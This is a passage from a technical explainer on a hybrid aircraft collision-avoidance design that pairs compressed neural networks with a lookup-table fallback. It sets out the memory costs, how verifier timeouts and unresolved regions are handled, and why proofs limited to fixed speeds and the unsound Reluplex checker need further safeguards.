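A network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons has 13,305 parameters, which take up 53 kB as 32-bit numbers. The hybrid design uses five such networks, one for each previous advisory, which need about 270 kB, and the list adds 4 kB. The part of the table that the proofs cover holds roughly 304,000 entries with five 16-bit scores each, or about 3 MB, so the hybrid design uses about a tenth of the memory. Comparing it with the full 4 GB table would be misleading, because that table also covers other speeds and vertical separations.

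The saving could be much larger if the proofs covered every speed. The same networks take both speeds as inputs, and the corresponding part of the table is about 370 MB. But covering every speed would require checking another 36.5 million boxes. At the rate of the 48-hour run, checking all the boxes would take about eight months, although many computers could share the work.

### What a timeout costs in this design

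If verification of an ordinary compressed network times out on a region, the risk there remains unknown. In the hybrid design, the developer adds that region to the list, and the aircraft uses the table there. The developer would do the same after finding a counterexample, so they don't need to find out whether the network's output differs from the table's in that region.

Storing the unresolved boxes takes memory, and the developer can calculate how much in advance. Each box needs 24 bytes for its coordinates and up to 80 bytes for the table's five scores at each of its eight corners. With 100 kB to spare, the system can therefore store almost 1,000 unresolved boxes, and the developer can stop the verifier once fewer than that remain. For the new networks, about 170 boxes need less than 20 kB. For the earlier networks, 40,600 boxes could need 4.2 MB, which is more than the part of the table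 those networks were meant to replace. The system would still follow the table's advice, but the compression would save no memory.

This works only with a trusted fallback and a quick way to tell whether the current input is in an unresolved region. Finding the box that contains the input is easy when only three inputs vary, but hardly feasible for a camera image with thousands of pixels. For a pruned network, the natural fallback is the original network, which would also have to be stored on board, so pruning could save time or energy but not memory.

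The proofs also cover only the two fixed speeds. Damour and colleagues argue that these usually represent the worst case, since slower aircraft lead to similar decisions. This still needs proof, and Bak and Tran found collisions at very different speeds. Any faults in the table also carry over to the system. Damour and colleagues therefore include the agreement proofs in a larger safety argument with 120 elements, along with simulations that compare the new design with the table. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* develops such an argument for the coming industry standard.

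A false proof is more dangerous here than a timeout because it keeps a box off the list, and the aircraft then relies on the network where its output may contradict the table. Reluplex does not guarantee soundness, so its proofs would need an independent check before anyone relied on them in flight.
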